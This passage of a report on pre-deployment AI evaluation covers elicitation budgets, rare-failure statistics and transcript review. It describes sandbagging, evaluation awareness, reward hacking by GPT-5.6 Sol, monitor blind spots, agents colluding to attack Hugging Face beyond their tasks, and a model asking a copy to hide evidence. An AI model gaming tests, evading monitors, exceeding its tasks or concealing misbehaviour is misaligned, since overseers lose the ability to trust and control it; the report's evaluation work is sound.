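**Tools and settings** cause failures that testers cannot diagnose from a summary score. NAAIMES warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state, for example with less precise weights or wrongly formatted prompts. It recommends comparing early results with published scores and investigating any large gap. An unreleased model has no published scores, so outside testers need the developer's figures for this check.

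Scaffolds can raise a model's score considerably. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that break a task into steps, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise each other. According to AISI, research has found that elicitation techniques can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The protocol dates from July 2025, so the range may not fit current models.

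Comparing scaffolds fairly also takes time, because each one needs its own repairs. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it tried a simple scaffold that condensed the model's earlier work whenever its memory filled up. This scaffold seemed to do worse than METR's usual one, but METR had spent much less time improving it.

**More attempts** help a model that succeeds occasionally. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

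1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50. A model can also revise its answer within one attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit answers repeatedly on five benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Counting the best submission instead of the first raised scores by 6 points on FrontierMath, which contains expert-level mathematics problems, and by 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert questions from many fields.

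On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model revise its answers added 25 points when the software marked each answer right or wrong, and 9 points without that feedback. Whether a tester should give this feedback depends on the threat. An attacker breaking into a computer usually sees at once whether an attempt has worked. Someone trying to grow a virus may wait days for a result and still not know which step failed, so instant feedback would overstate how much the model could help.

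**Fine-tuning**, or training the model further on examples of the task, is the method least likely to fit into a week. It needs grey-box access, suitable examples, a training run and a repeat of the tests. Charnock and colleagues argue that it gives a more reliable upper limit on ability than prompting does. That limit can still be too low. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that a model may do better by using strategies no human would use than by imitating human examples, or may need more examples than the tester has.

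### o1-preview in September 2024

The o1-preview system card (OpenAI, 2024) includes an early case of unfinished elicitation in a model that reasoned at length before answering. METR had access to an early version for about a week, then to o1-preview itself for six days.

With a basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than public models. It struggled to use tools and to respond to the results of its actions. But METR noticed that it seemed better than public models at writing code in one step, making sensible plans and giving advice, so METR tried a scaffold that used these strengths. In this scaffold, o1-preview advised other models, and the software chose among several options at each step. The new agent performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model, did with METR's standard scaffold.

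The changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, which suggests that the basic scaffold suited OpenAI's o1-preview unusually badly. If METR had stopped before adapting the scaffold, readers might have concluded that o1-preview was less capable than its public rivals.

Even with the higher score, METR could not confidently put an upper limit on o1-preview's abilities in the time it had. The model reasoned and planned well, a little work on the scaffold had produced large gains, and METR thought only a small proportion of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limits. METR expected more computing power or a little fine-tuning to raise the results. On a harder set of AI research tasks, the adapted agent made real progress on two out of seven, but a slow API made the comparison with other models imprecise.

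Testing a model before it is finished can also understate its ability. In OpenAI's own hacking tests, with 12 attempts at each challenge, a near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7% of the high-school challenges and 2.5% of the professional ones. The final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%.

### How scores rise with the token budget

In 2024, METR could only predict that a larger budget would help o1-preview. By 2026, researchers had measured the effect on newer models.

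In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests in which models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular ran similar tests with up to 1,000 turns. Until about November 2025, a larger budget rarely changed results, because models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. The newest models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models first solved about 8% of AISI's tasks somewhere between 10 million and 50 million tokens.

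Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If B₀ is a starting budget, B a larger one, and k the gain per doubling, then

score(B) ≈ score(B₀) + k × log₂(B/B₀)

In an illustration from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times between the two, so k, the gain per doubling, is about 5.4 percentage points. The score can't keep rising by this much with every doubling, because it can't exceed 100%.

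A later analysis, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, explains why low token budgets hide so much of a model's ability. The number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task can take billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. An expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step network attack, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

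In the same analysis, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated cyber time horizon at the frontier, measured at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to about 14. The larger budget also made the trend across models released in the past year about 60% steeper. AISI had measured its doubling time of 4.7 months with the smaller budget, so a tester who uses it to decide how long an old result stays valid may wait too long to retest.

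Outside cybersecurity, the benefit of a larger budget varies more. McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at typical published budgets with scores at much larger ones, averaging across their six models.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
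| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are weak evidence of a plateau, because the larger budget was less than twice the top of the typical range. HealthBench is better evidence, because the budget rose more than 600-fold and the score hardly moved. The FrontierMath gain was measured on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

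Codex-Max's performance also levelled off in METR's tests. The model could use 32 million tokens per attempt but improved only modestly beyond 5 million, and METR concluded that a larger budget was unlikely to help. AISI cites METR's work as a sign that its own cyber findings may not apply to all software engineering.

The two groups' token counts are not directly comparable, because Codex-Max used extra tokens per action for technical reasons. The choice of tasks may also explain part of the difference, since METR had very few tasks that would take a person more than 20 hours, and shorter tasks need fewer tokens. If so, scores on longer software tasks might have kept rising beyond 5 million tokens.

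AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A tester with limited money and time should therefore give the largest budgets to cyber and AI research tasks, and spend less on long runs of biology questions whose answers the model cannot check.

### Whether newer models need less elicitation

Newer models need less help to reach a given level of performance. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved tasks with fewer output tokens on four of six benchmarks, including the cyber one. In May 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow cyber tests, even with only 2.5 million tokens. The longest task would take a person 12 hours. If a danger threshold were set at that level, a tester would not have needed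 an elaborate setup to find that these models had reached it.

Finding the limit of a newer model's ability takes more work. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks, and on three of them the gains were mostly on the harder tasks. Newer models also gained more from large budgets. AISI reports that one recent model's cyber horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when its budget increased 20-fold. If a tester keeps the old budget for every new model, the gap between measured and real ability can grow with each release.

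Newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. So a tester can't assume that the setup that worked best for the last model will bring out every ability of the next one.

These studies measured the effect of budgets and provide less evidence about how much scaffold work a model needs. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used one simple scaffold for all their main tests, so their results are a lower bound on what more specialised software could achieve. They also found that running several short attempts in parallel helped least on tasks where the model works in a lasting environment, such as a software project. Most agentic tests work this way. Buying more processors therefore cannot fully replace one long run, which may not fit in the testing window.

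### Plotting the curve

A tester who has run out of time should at least find out whether the score was still rising. Checking this for token budgets takes no extra runs if the tester gives each run a large budget and records how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. The tester can then work out what the score would have been at every smaller budget.

The curve can slightly understate performance at smaller budgets. In METR's tests, some models' scores jumped near the end because the software reminded them to submit their work before the tokens ran out. A model with a smaller budget would have received that reminder earlier.

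McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of the curve. If y(B) is the score in percentage points at the largest budget and y(B/2) the score at half of it, the slope is

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀(2)

The growth rate, g, is the number of percentage points a score would gain from a tenfold increase in token budget at the current rate. In one study, growth counts as weak when g is below 1. If a score rises from 40% to 43% as the budget doubles from 25 million to 50 million tokens, g is about 10, so the test has clearly stopped too early. All ten models in the study's main cyber suite were still above the cut-off at 50 million tokens.

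This measure needs many runs. The cyber suite had 355, with five runs on each of 71 tasks. One success in the second half of the budget adds 0.28 points to the score and gives a g of 0.9, while two give 1.9, so a single lucky run can decide whether the curve counts as flat. With 50 runs, the curve counts as flat only if none succeeds in the second half, and even then the true rate of such successes could be as high as 6%.

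A flat curve is also evidence only about the setup that produced it. On The Last Ones, the curves for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview flattened, probably because Sonnet 4.5 could not get far and Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. A time limit or a cap on turns can also flatten a curve.

Testers should therefore also plot the score after each round of repairs. If the last repair still raised the score, as the new scaffold did for o1-preview, the search for repairs was unfinished. If several different repairs in a row made no difference, testers have a better reason to stop.

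AISI is developing methods to predict the result of a long run from several short ones. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra computing power no longer lets a model solve new tasks. Both remain open problems. NAAIMES also leaves open which steps testers with few resources should prioritise, and whether versions of a test that use fewer resources count as good practice.

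### Adding a safety margin

If the score was still rising when the test ended, the tester can add a margin to it before comparing it with the threshold. METR (2024), in a report on improvements made after training, recommends a margin for abilities that further work could unlock, whether by the developer before the next evaluation or by outsiders who steal the model's weights.

The budget formula gives a rough estimate of the margin. Suppose a model scores 20% with 5 million tokens, its score has been rising by 5.4 points per doubling, and an attacker could use 50 million. The attacker's budget is 3.3 doublings larger, so the margin is about 18 points, and the tester should compare 38% with the threshold. The gain per doubling has to be measured on the same model in the same domain. A figure from cyber tests would have greatly overstated the margin for Codex-Max, whose curve was nearly flat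 by 5 million tokens.

The effect of missing scaffold work is harder to estimate because it does not follow a smooth curve. One option is to use the developer's or tester's records for earlier models. If the last model's score rose by 15 points between the first week of testing and the best result anyone had six months later, 15 points is a reasonable starting margin for the new one. This requires someone to keep testing old models after their release, when interest in them has usually faded.

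Testers may add a margin to a score because a short test can understate a model's ability, but the margin can be so large that the result no longer informs a decision. If the adjustment turns a score of 20% into a range of 25% to 70%, and the threshold is 50%, the tester should report that the test did not show whether the model reaches the threshold. The developer can then take precautions or pay for more days of testing.

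### Matching effort to a real attacker

Another approach is for testers to try only as hard to bring out a model's abilities as an attacker would. AISI suggests considering an attacker's skill with elicitation techniques, knowledge of the subject, and the computing power they can afford. Zhang adds organisation, infrastructure and time. An ability that only a well-funded team could bring out may not matter for a threshold about novices, but it matters a great deal for one about state programmes.

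Cost is rarely a good reason to stop at a small token budget. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $10 and one in 20 succeeds, a success costs $200, which many individual criminals could afford.

Cost per success usually falls at first as the token budget per run rises, because very short runs almost never succeed. It rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a mistake it can't recover from. The lowest point on this cost curve shows what a thrifty attacker would spend. A state programme with one valuable target would probably spend more, so for that threat the tester should look at the whole curve.

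Time is the hardest resource for testers to match, because they may have only a week, while attackers can work on a released model for months and learn from each other. A novice who could never build a good scaffold can download one that an expert has published. Token prices also tend to fall, so an attack that is too expensive at launch may become affordable while the model is still in use. It is therefore safer to assume that a novice will eventually have good tools and a large budget, and to limit only the novice's knowledge and practical skill.

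### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

The search described so far assumes that the model is trying to succeed. A model that recognises a test might instead perform badly on purpose. The resulting score would be too low however many days the tester spent on scaffolds and budgets. (Reward hacking has the opposite effect and can push a score too high.)

METR thought Codex-Max could probably recognise METR's tasks as tests fairly easily, as earlier models had. The 81 transcripts in which it looked for sandbagging, and found none, came from three sources:

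| Source | Transcripts | How METR checked them for sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks | 31, of which 11 were from an early checkpoint | Monitor, with staff reviewing anything it flagged |
| Tests of strategies for subverting oversight | 20 | Monitor, with staff reviewing anything it flagged |
| Scenarios that tempt the model to cause harm | 30 | Staff read all of them |

The monitor was another AI model, GPT-5, which had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in an earlier test. If it catches real cases equally well, finding none in the 51 transcripts it scanned means, with 95% confidence, that sandbagging occurs in at most about 7% of such runs. But only the 31 AI research transcripts came from tests of ability, where a low score could hide a danger. For those alone, the upper limit is about 12%.

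Both figures depend on the artificial examples resembling real ones. If a model underperformed without reasoning about it in words, the monitor would have nothing to detect. METR also saw some non-standard language in the reasoning, such as "code illusions", which can make transcripts harder to interpret.

METR therefore relied on other evidence. Codex-Max's time horizon was consistent with its scores on other benchmarks and with the developer's expectations. If the model had held back only on METR's tasks, its time horizon should have been lower than that evidence suggested. METR also considered the model too unreliable on long tasks to mislead testers in a sophisticated way without leaving evidence. That argument weakens as models become more reliable.

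The check also takes time. At 20 minutes per transcript, one person would need about 16 working days to read the 385 main runs that METR checked for reward hacking. An automatic monitor makes the job manageable, but NAAIMES advises comparing its judgments with those of human readers on a representative sample. Testers can prepare that comparison before they get access by using transcripts from an older model.

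Limited access to a model can be a greater obstacle than limited time. A tester who can't see the model's reasoning may be unable to tell whether it failed a task deliberately or lacked the ability. Developers may also attach conditions to seeing the reasoning. For example, OpenAI could keep a copy of anything METR sent to the version of Codex-Max with visible reasoning, and a tester with secret tasks may not accept that condition.

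Evaluation awareness can distort results even when a model is not trying to fail. A model that recognises a test might refuse more often, or behave better, than it would with real users. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which might have shown a low rate of deception in tests because it recognised them.

Evaluators can check whether a model behaves differently when tested by changing only the signs that it is in a test. Apollo did something similar with o1-preview in 2024, using pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the model appeared to have been deployed already. According to OpenAI, the model sometimes went along with the developer's goals in the pre-deployment version so that it could pursue its own goal later. The settings were artificial and Apollo had strongly urged the model to pursue that goal, so the results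 show that the behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

A tester could use the same method for capabilities by giving the model one set of tasks with obvious signs of a test and another set without them. Detecting a moderate difference would take about 200 attempts with each version, the same as for comparing two checkpoints. Making a test look real is also difficult, especially for tasks that no ordinary user would request.

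NAAIMES recommends that testers report any case in which a model mentions that it may be in a test, and how this may have affected the results. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and in July 2026 the network still considered measuring this an open research problem. Deeper access may eventually help, because testers with white-box access can look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning can sometimes bring out an ability that the model does not show when prompted. Both methods require the developer's agreement and preparation before the testing window opens.

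## Long agentic tasks and rare failures

Long agentic tasks make every round of elicitation take longer. Testers may also need thousands of runs to see even one rare failure. More computers help testers find rare failures but do little to shorten the rounds.

### Rounds of running and repair

Suppose a model takes 24 hours to attempt a task. With 100 copies running at once, testers have 100 attempts by the next day. If all 100 fail because the scaffold mishandled the final submission, testers need another 24 hours to find out whether their repair worked. A seven-day window therefore allows at most seven rounds of testing, however many computers the testers have.

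If W is the length of the window, r the length of a run, and f the time it takes to read the failures and fix their cause, the number of rounds is at most

W / (r + f)

rounded down. If reading and fixing take eight hours, the seven rounds become five. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to break into Zero Energy, UK AISI's simulated network. At that length a week holds only three full rounds, even if the repairs take no time at all.

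Parallel copies help when testers have several ideas. They can try five possible repairs on the same day instead of one a day. They can also test a repair on a shorter task first, or restart a run from a saved point just before it went wrong. But testers can't repair a problem that hasn't appeared yet, and in a long run an early problem often hides a later one. If every run stops in its third hour, for example, testers won't discover that a tool breaks in the twentieth.

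This limit gets tighter as models improve. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If a model is five times as fast, a task that takes a person 160 hours takes the model 32, and a week allows five rounds. If the next model can handle tasks twice as long, that falls to two.

### The shortage of long tasks

Testers also need tasks that are hard enough for the model to fail. METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This made its estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

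When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the results provide little evidence for an upper limit on its ability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, and longer ones are expensive to calibrate. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and timing three people on each of 20 such tasks would cost at least $480,000. Lee doubts that METR could easily find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs for a month. The work would also take longer than almost any testing window, so testers have to finish it before they get access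 to the model.

Evaluators can avoid part of the cost by estimating human times instead of measuring them, as METR does for most of its long tasks, or by using work that software can easily check. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, the model has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), current agents can complete some of these tasks that would take people weeks. However, METR found agents much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an opponent will do, so a test of only easily checked work would overstate how well a model could evade a security team for a week.

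### What a clean set of runs rules out

Long runs are few, and a tester who sees no success or no misbehaviour in a few runs may be tempted to report that the model can't or won't do it. A simple formula shows how much such a result rules out. If an event happens in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

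upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 runs, this is close to 3/n.

| Runs without an event | Upper bound on its rate | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 event would have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.05% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each of METR's two software projects of more than 20 hours. Five failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 45% on either project, which is just low enough to support METR's view that the model's 50% time horizon was under 20 hours. Four failures in four attempts would not have been enough. But only two of the five attempts used the final checkpoint, and two failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 78% for that checkpoint. METR's conclusion therefore depends on the two checkpoints being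 about equally capable, and on the much larger set of shorter tasks.

METR also put Codex-Max in three fictional scenarios where it could cause a death, blackmail someone or leak information. The model did none of these in ten runs of each scenario. The upper bound on its rate of misaligned acts is 9.5% over all 30 runs and 26% for any one scenario.

Whether such a bound is reassuring depends on how often people will use the model. If a model handles a million tasks a day, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks will happen about 100 times a day, but a test with 1,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of catching it. To have a 95% chance, testers need about 30,000 runs, which is affordable for short questions but not for long agentic tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy at a median cost of $168 a run, so 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million. A tester with 100 machines and runs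 that take 24 hours each could complete 700 runs in a week, enough for an upper bound of about 0.4% on the failure rate.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that testers notice every event. If a monitor catches only half the events, the upper bound roughly doubles. The bound also applies only to the situations tested, so 30,000 harmless runs of one scenario prove little about another.

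Measuring very high reliability is difficult for a similar reason. METR does not publish a 99% time horizon, because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Estimating rare behaviour from smaller samples

Researchers have developed ways to estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs without waiting for it to appear. The right method depends on why the behaviour is rare. It may be triggered only by a few unusual prompts, or by an ordinary prompt but only once in thousands of attempts.

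Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied rare prompts. They first estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the harmful behaviour, even if it never does so in a single attempt. Then they look at how quickly the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows. If p is the probability for a prompt, they convert it to a score

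ψ = −log(−log p)

For the most dangerous prompts, this score rises by about the same amount each time the number of prompts doubles. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the much larger number of prompts expected after release.

Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of tests, which tried to predict the single most dangerous prompt, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A forecast that is too low can make an unsafe model look safe.

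The method assumes the test prompts come from the same source as later prompts, and that attackers don't adapt. A tester whose prompts are less inventive than real attackers' will get a forecast that is too low. Most of the experiments also used the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, so an outside tester would need grey-box access to repeat them with little compute.

Testing each request only once can miss harmful answers that a model gives rarely, but that a persistent user could get by repeating the request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. One, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked each once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each 10,000 times.

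To avoid so many attempts, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the alteration. If q(x) is the probability that the altered model gives answer x, and p(x) the probability that the original does, the estimate from k answers is

(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. An answer that the alteration made 100 times more likely counts for one hundredth. With this method, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and the researchers needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with plain repetition. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could change the probability by several factors of ten, so testers should try several wordings.

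*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining a model's weights to make a rare event common. The method was tested on events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 128 samples from the retrained model usually gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the truth. If the estimate is one in 10 million, the true rate could therefore be as high as one in 600,000. That is imprecise, but far more informative than seeing no events in 1,000 runs.

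These methods can fail without warning. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that some estimators return exactly zero because their search never found the event, while others tend to overestimate. They suggest that people checking for catastrophic risks may prefer estimators that overestimate. A tester should never report a zero from such a method as evidence that the behaviour can't happen.

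Importance sampling is not yet practical for a week-long test of a frontier model. It requires access to the model's internals, and the published experiments used models far smaller than those developers now release. It is also hard to apply to long tasks, because the correction p(x)/q(x) is a product of one ratio per token. Over millions of tokens, small differences between p and q can compound until a few runs dominate the estimate.

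### Simulating a release with earlier conversations

OpenAI has tried a more direct approach, announced in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the full method and results in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release.

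In the main trial, the researchers forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4. They fixed their predictions before looking at the results from real use, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Across this and two earlier releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate. For rates that changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

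A much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, was harder to beat. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories and less accurate in the other nine, and by the researchers' main statistical measure it was no better overall. It was more useful where behaviour had changed substantially, with the smaller error in eight of 11 such categories. Testers most need to find these categories, but nobody knows in advance which they are.

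The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

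Simulation has an advantage over ordinary tests because it is harder to recognise as a test. A GPT-5.2 detector classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of both real and simulated conversations. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would therefore have fewer clues in a simulation.

Outside testers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44 times with WildChat, compared with 1.75 times with recent private data. This is practical for a tester with a week, because the replies are short and can be generated in parallel.

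Sample size still limits the method. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The simulation therefore works well for estimating fairly common misbehaviour, but it will probably miss the rare disasters that matter most in dangerous capability testing.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its three time horizons

Reward hacking can make a result unusable even when testers have plenty of runs. METR ran into this problem in June 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

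METR's usual figure counts attempts that involved cheating as failures, but METR also calculated the figure with those attempts counted as successes and with them left out.

| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | About 2 hours 45 minutes | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Counted as success | About 3 hours 48 minutes | More than 270 hours |
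| Left out | Not reported | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |

METR confirmed 14 reward hacks in 385 runs of Codex-Max, and the choice of how to count them changed the time horizon by a factor of about 1.4. Even when METR counted the hacks as successes and removed seven faulty tasks, the horizon was only about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same choice changed the horizon by a factor of at least 24, and METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

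Each way of scoring the cheating attempts has a different flaw. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, although it may never have tried. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model's limit.

The best solution is to close the loophole, make the rules clearer and run the task again. METR thinks that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat, so clearer rules could help. But rerunning the task takes another round, which can last a day or more for the longest tasks. Testers who expect cheating should run a few long tasks as soon as they get access, so that they find the loopholes while there is still time to fix them.

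Cheating can be evidence of a dangerous ability. A model that gets into a test's hidden files in an unintended way has shown some skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. A tester assessing cybersecurity should record how the model did it, even if the run counts as a failure when estimating the model's time horizon.

### Budgeting for transcript review

Testers can find cheating only if a person or a program reads the transcripts of what the model did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts from automated safety tests, many of them dozens of pages long. CAISI, the US institute, decided that reading every transcript by hand was infeasible. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), it describes giving each transcript to three AI reviewers, along with a list of known kinds of cheating and information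 about the intended solution, then combining their scores.

An AI monitor can save most of the time staff spend reading runs. For Codex-Max, METR's monitor cut the number of runs that staff had to check from 385 to 27. At 20 minutes per run, that reduces the reading from about 128 hours to nine. The monitor had caught 95% of known reward hacks by earlier models.

Reviewers may do much worse on other material. *BenchShield* (2026) reports a test in which an AI judge saw the task, the transcript and the final result for 40 runs, but no records from the grading software. The judge missed 65% of the reward hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. A transcript can show what an agent attempted without showing whether the attempt affected the score. Testers should therefore save the grading software's records and the state of the test environment, and give them to the reviewer along with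 the transcript.

Published accuracy figures may also come from much shorter transcripts. The main tests in *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for reward-hack detectors, exclude transcripts over 32,000 tokens, while a single attempt by Codex-Max could use 1,000 times that many.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reviewers find explicit signs of reward hacking better than subtle ones, and work best with human checks. It suggests reading successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, and runs by models that solved hard tasks while failing easy ones. It also suggests reading runs that hit a token limit or a tool error, since these may reveal a fault in the test.

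A selection like this is good for finding problems, but it can't show how common they are. To estimate that, testers also need to read a random sample of the runs that the monitor did not flag. Suppose the monitor flags 70 of 1,000 runs, and one person reads 50 of the others. If those 50 runs contain no cheating, the zero-failure formula still gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the rate of cheating in the unflagged runs, or about 54 runs. If two people also read each flagged run, and every reading takes 20 minutes, the total work takes about 63 hours. Four people could do this in two days, so the tester should reserve both the people and the days before testing starts.

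METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how much an AI reviewer can do and how much it can get wrong. Three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They used about $400,000 of AI credits. The work would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

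But the AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments, and these could have misled even a perfect reader.

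### Many agents working together

The incident METR was investigating also showed that a test of one agent can miss what agents do together. OpenAI had started a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and around 700 of those then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI's test was scored.

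Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of faults in the evaluation. They worked together to look for a way to get a passing score anyway. Some assigned work to others, some shared tools, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. METR believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time.

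An ordinary capability test, which runs each copy separately, would have underestimated what these models could do together and might also have missed how readily they would join in. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

Contact between agents also breaks the assumption that runs are independent. Suppose only one agent in 10,000 would set up a way for the others to communicate. A test of 100 separate agents would almost certainly miss this behaviour, but a group of 20,000 would have an 86% chance of including at least one such agent. The others could then follow its example, making a rare behaviour common in the group. An upper bound from separate runs may therefore not apply once the agents can reach each other.

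Time and memory also mattered. The agents opened their main channel on 8 July and began the attack three days later. Messages remained available after an agent lost its recent memory or stopped running, so later agents could build on earlier work. A single model that keeps notes between sessions could also build on its own earlier work. Most tests start each run with no memory of earlier ones and end it when the task ends. To examine this behaviour, a tester has to let the model return to the same notes over several sessions, which can't run in parallel.

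The incident is limited evidence about released models. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with some of its cyber safeguards switched off. METR also did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Still, the internal model was already running on OpenAI's computers, so it could cause harm without being released.

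### Behaviour inside the developer's own systems

A tester with an API account sees how a model behaves on the tester's tasks. The model may have very different opportunities inside the company that built it, where it can work on real code for long periods and use internal tools. When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June, much of its evidence about the model's behaviour inside OpenAI came from incidents that OpenAI chose to share. In some, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

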